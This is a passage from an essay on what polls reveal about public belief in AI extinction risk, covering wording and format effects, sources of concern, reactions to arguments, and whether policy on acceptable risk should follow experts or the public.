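| An earlier YouGov poll | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
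| A newer YouGov poll | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

The POLITICO figures are second-hand, taken from the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The four results can't show a trend because the wording changed each time. The last row is odd because "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so concern about it should be at least as common as concern about AI alone.

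A condition in the question can also affect the result. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, asked about harm from AI that companies develop without proper safeguards. It is hard to deny that such AI could cause harm, because people would not usually call safeguards proper if they failed to prevent it.

The largest known effect of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and the US, according to a post that Williams co-wrote with the institute. These people first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then had to fill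 in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were:

| Event by 2100 | Answered as a percentage | Answered as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The new format lowered the public's median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by a factor of 600,000. In the first format, the median was between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and its AI experts (3%). In the second, it was one-hundredth of the chance that lightning will kill a given person.

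People don't seem to have had either number in mind before the institute asked. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A further test could give the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, a staff member wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 600, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by only a factor of eight.

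People's opinions about the speed of AI development seem much more stable. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, at 63% and 64%, even though Pew Research Center recorded 16% as "not sure" and the AP-NORC percentages add up to almost 100% without such a group. A poll can therefore be a fairly good guide to whether people want AI to slow down, even if it is nearly useless for finding out what probability they give to extinction.

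### Agreeing with a statement and naming a priority

In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed with the statement, though this doesn't mean they considered the risk a priority of their own.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that when Seismic asked people in the five countries about important problems without prompting them, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Even among causes of human extinction, AI worried fewer people than at least four others did in the earlier YouGov poll.

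The two kinds of result are compatible. It is easy to agree that a danger matters when the pollster mentions only that danger, but ranking problems makes people compare it with their other concerns. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, and someone who has trouble paying for food this week may reasonably think less about a danger whose timing is unknown.

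SmarterArticles argues that people who truly believed AI might destroy humanity would do something about it. The post notes that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which its organisers called the largest AI safety protest yet, and that AI was not among the 16 worries Gallup measured in March.

The missing category is poor evidence that few people feel strongly, because people can't choose a worry that Gallup didn't offer. The small march is somewhat better evidence, but people also stay home when they think protest is useless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the film "Terminator", in which robots turn on people, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

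Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to give people a stronger reason to act on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers recommend that campaigners talk about such everyday harms to create demand for policies that reduce AI risk in general, including the risk of catastrophe.

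This may be good campaigning advice, but if campaigners follow it, polls will become harder to interpret. More people will worry about AI because of their jobs or their children, and anyone who cites the increase as evidence of growing fear of extinction will be wrong.

### Where public concern comes from

Ordinary people seem to have learned about AI's most extreme danger largely from experts, so their concern is less valuable as new evidence than it would be if they had noticed signs of danger that experts had missed. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), Neri and Cozman analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that people who linked AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts taking public positions, since there had been no disasters to cause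 it. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were the most famous people giving such warnings at the time, although neither was an AI researcher.

Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and the data end four years before ChatGPT. Since then, many people have used AI themselves, and some incidents have made the news. However, almost everyone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face must have learned about it from journalists, companies or researchers.

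If people worry only because experts do, their worry adds nothing to the experts' warnings as evidence. Suppose, as in the first section, that an expert raises the alarm with probability 0.6 if a danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The public can't judge the danger for itself. It becomes worried with probability 0.5 after an alarm and 0.3 without one, because films also frighten people. The probability of a worried public is then:

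- if the danger is real: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42
- if it is not: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34

For a listener who knows only that the public is worried, that worry has a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, enough to raise an estimate of 2% to about 2.5%. The increase comes entirely from the chance that the public heard an expert's warning. A listener who has already heard the warning should be at about 6%, and a poll showing widespread worry should not change that estimate, because after a warning the public is equally likely to worry whether or not the expert is right. Counting both the warning and the poll would count the same evidence twice.

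In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* showing that what people read can change how much they fear AI. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes the three online experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe. Since AI was equally dangerous for every group, this increase was not evidence that AI is more dangerous.

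Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, as critics of the pause letter had claimed. They found no sign of this. Participants stayed much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, even after reading about catastrophe. This is good evidence that such stories don't distract the public from present harms, at least in the short term. But the critics were also concerned about the attention of politicians, funders and journalists, which an experiment on the public can't measure.

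Politics also affects how people see AI. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had almost exactly reversed, to 44% and 56%, while overall confidence barely changed. Supporters of both parties had watched the same technology develop, so the best explanation is probably that Donald Trump became president in between and sided with the AI companies. Partisan loyalty of this kind would move opinion whether or not AI was dangerous.

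### Whether people can judge the arguments

Public concern that comes from hearing an expert's warning could still add evidence if people were good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested how Americans respond to the arguments on their AI Impacts list. They ran four small polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll.

Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of ten arguments for AI risk, or a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music. They rated how compelling the argument was from 1 to 5 and estimated the probability again.

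In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their probability estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The risk arguments increased the average by only about 1.3 percentage points. In the first round, where the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Whether an argument makes people more or less worried may therefore depend on whether they also see counterarguments.

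The argument about music was rated the third most compelling. It is quite a good argument that AI will help make music, and some people may have rated it on that basis. It ranked third from last at raising probabilities, ahead of two genuine arguments for AI risk.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. One likely reason is that it mentions experts' estimates of around 5% or less, while participants started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and trusts the experts should lower their estimate after learning that experts give 5%, and this may be why the argument failed to frighten people. The same text might raise the estimate of someone who starts at 0.1%.

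These results are only suggestive. The poll had 500 participants, and about 45 read each of the eleven texts. Grace called it small and scrappy. The answer format mattered here too. People gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from ranges such as "below 1%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

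The audience in the Harvard study heard a longer argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk by Nate Soares, whose book with Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much they already knew:

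| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

After about an hour, the people who knew least had moved furthest towards the speaker's view and had become more confident. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have deferred to a fluent speaker. Separating these explanations would have required a similar audience to hear an equally fluent sceptic. The self-described experts had probably heard the arguments before, which would explain why most of them didn't change their estimates. Two lowered their estimates, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

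The event is also a good example of selection bias. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. When students surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same sentence in 2024, about 40% agreed. The event was almost two years later and drew people from outside the university, but much of the difference must be due to who chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

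### What people know at first hand

The public has much better evidence about what AI is already doing. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those had found chatbots helpful. In the whole sample, 56% remembered mistaking something made by AI for something real. Respondents were describing their own experience, so a researcher who wants to know how often AI misleads people should ask them.

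Parents, pupils and teachers can also see effects at school that AI researchers can't. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Some of these adults have no recent experience of schools, so teachers' answers alone would be more informative. In a separate report, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44%. Quinnipiac asked both questions in March 2026.

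Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In a comparison Pew published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) asked 1,005 US adults the same questions the university had earlier asked several hundred experts. The public was considerably more negative about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. It isn't obvious that the experts are right about this. They know more about AI, but they also tend to like it and often earn their living from it, and few study how children learn.

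First-hand knowledge has limits even in people's own jobs. Theusch told the reporter he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night along his interstate highway. He knows what driving a truck involves, which helps him judge what a machine would have to do, but he is no better placed than anyone else to know when such trucks will arrive. Many people have never used AI, so their views must come from elsewhere. YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. But 48% of daily users also told researchers at Rutgers University that AI worried them.

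People also have reasonable grounds for an opinion on whether to trust the companies, after decades of dealing with the technology industry. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 76% said businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. CBS News (2026) found in May that large majorities thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power and replace human workers, and that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. This distrust is only indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A company that deserves distrust is more likely to cut corners on safety, but that doesn't show whether cutting corners would be fatal.

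### Consent and evidence

A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation carries a 2% chance of death. If the patient refuses the operation, that isn't evidence that the surgeon's estimate is wrong. But the surgeon still has to respect the decision, because the life at risk is the patient's.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Let p be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and a the highest probability a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. The person will want to restrict AI if

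p > a

Two people can agree that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about restrictions, because one would accept a 5% risk and the other no more than 0.1%. Researchers can try to estimate the probability, but nobody is an expert on how much risk is acceptable, so it makes sense to ask the people who would bear it. When most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, they may think the probability is high, or they may see little benefit for themselves and so accept very little risk. In the second case, the poll is a reason for politicians to act but not evidence about the size of the danger.

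The superintelligence statement of October 2025 treats scientific consensus and public buy-in as separate conditions. Even if scientists unanimously agreed that the risk was only 1%, the public would still be free to refuse that risk.

Others think policy on risk should follow expert judgement. The American judge Stephen Breyer argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that public alarm pushed regulators into spending huge sums on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. He wanted a small group of expert civil servants to set priorities. The Forecasting Research Institute's test is a strong argument for his view, because a government that followed the public's estimate of p would have to choose between 2% and 1 in 30 million. Voters with a wildly mistaken idea of a danger aren't making an informed choice, any more than a patient who refuses an operation for the same reason.

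The analogy with a patient is also imperfect, because patients decide only for themselves, while a majority that votes to slow AI decides for everyone. That includes sick people who might have benefited from faster research and haven't consented to the delay. But people in countries with no leading AI company also have no vote on what American companies build, although they would share in any catastrophe.

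Breyer's proposal works best when experts agree on the size of a risk and the public doesn't believe them. Experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI, so an official who wants to follow expert judgement must first choose which experts to follow. Even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable. It therefore seems right for experts to advise on p and for elected governments to answer to the public on a.

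Current polls are only a rough guide to the public's tolerance for AI risk, because most of them ask whether people worry about AI or want it to slow down, not how much risk they would accept and for what benefits. A better poll would explain the range of expert estimates and the expected benefits, give people time to discuss them, and then ask for the highest risk they would accept. It should ask half of them for a percentage and the other half for odds of 1 in X. If the two groups' answers still differed by a factor of thousands, the public's preferred limit would be no more usable than its forecast of the risk, and officials would do better to ask people which specific rules they support.
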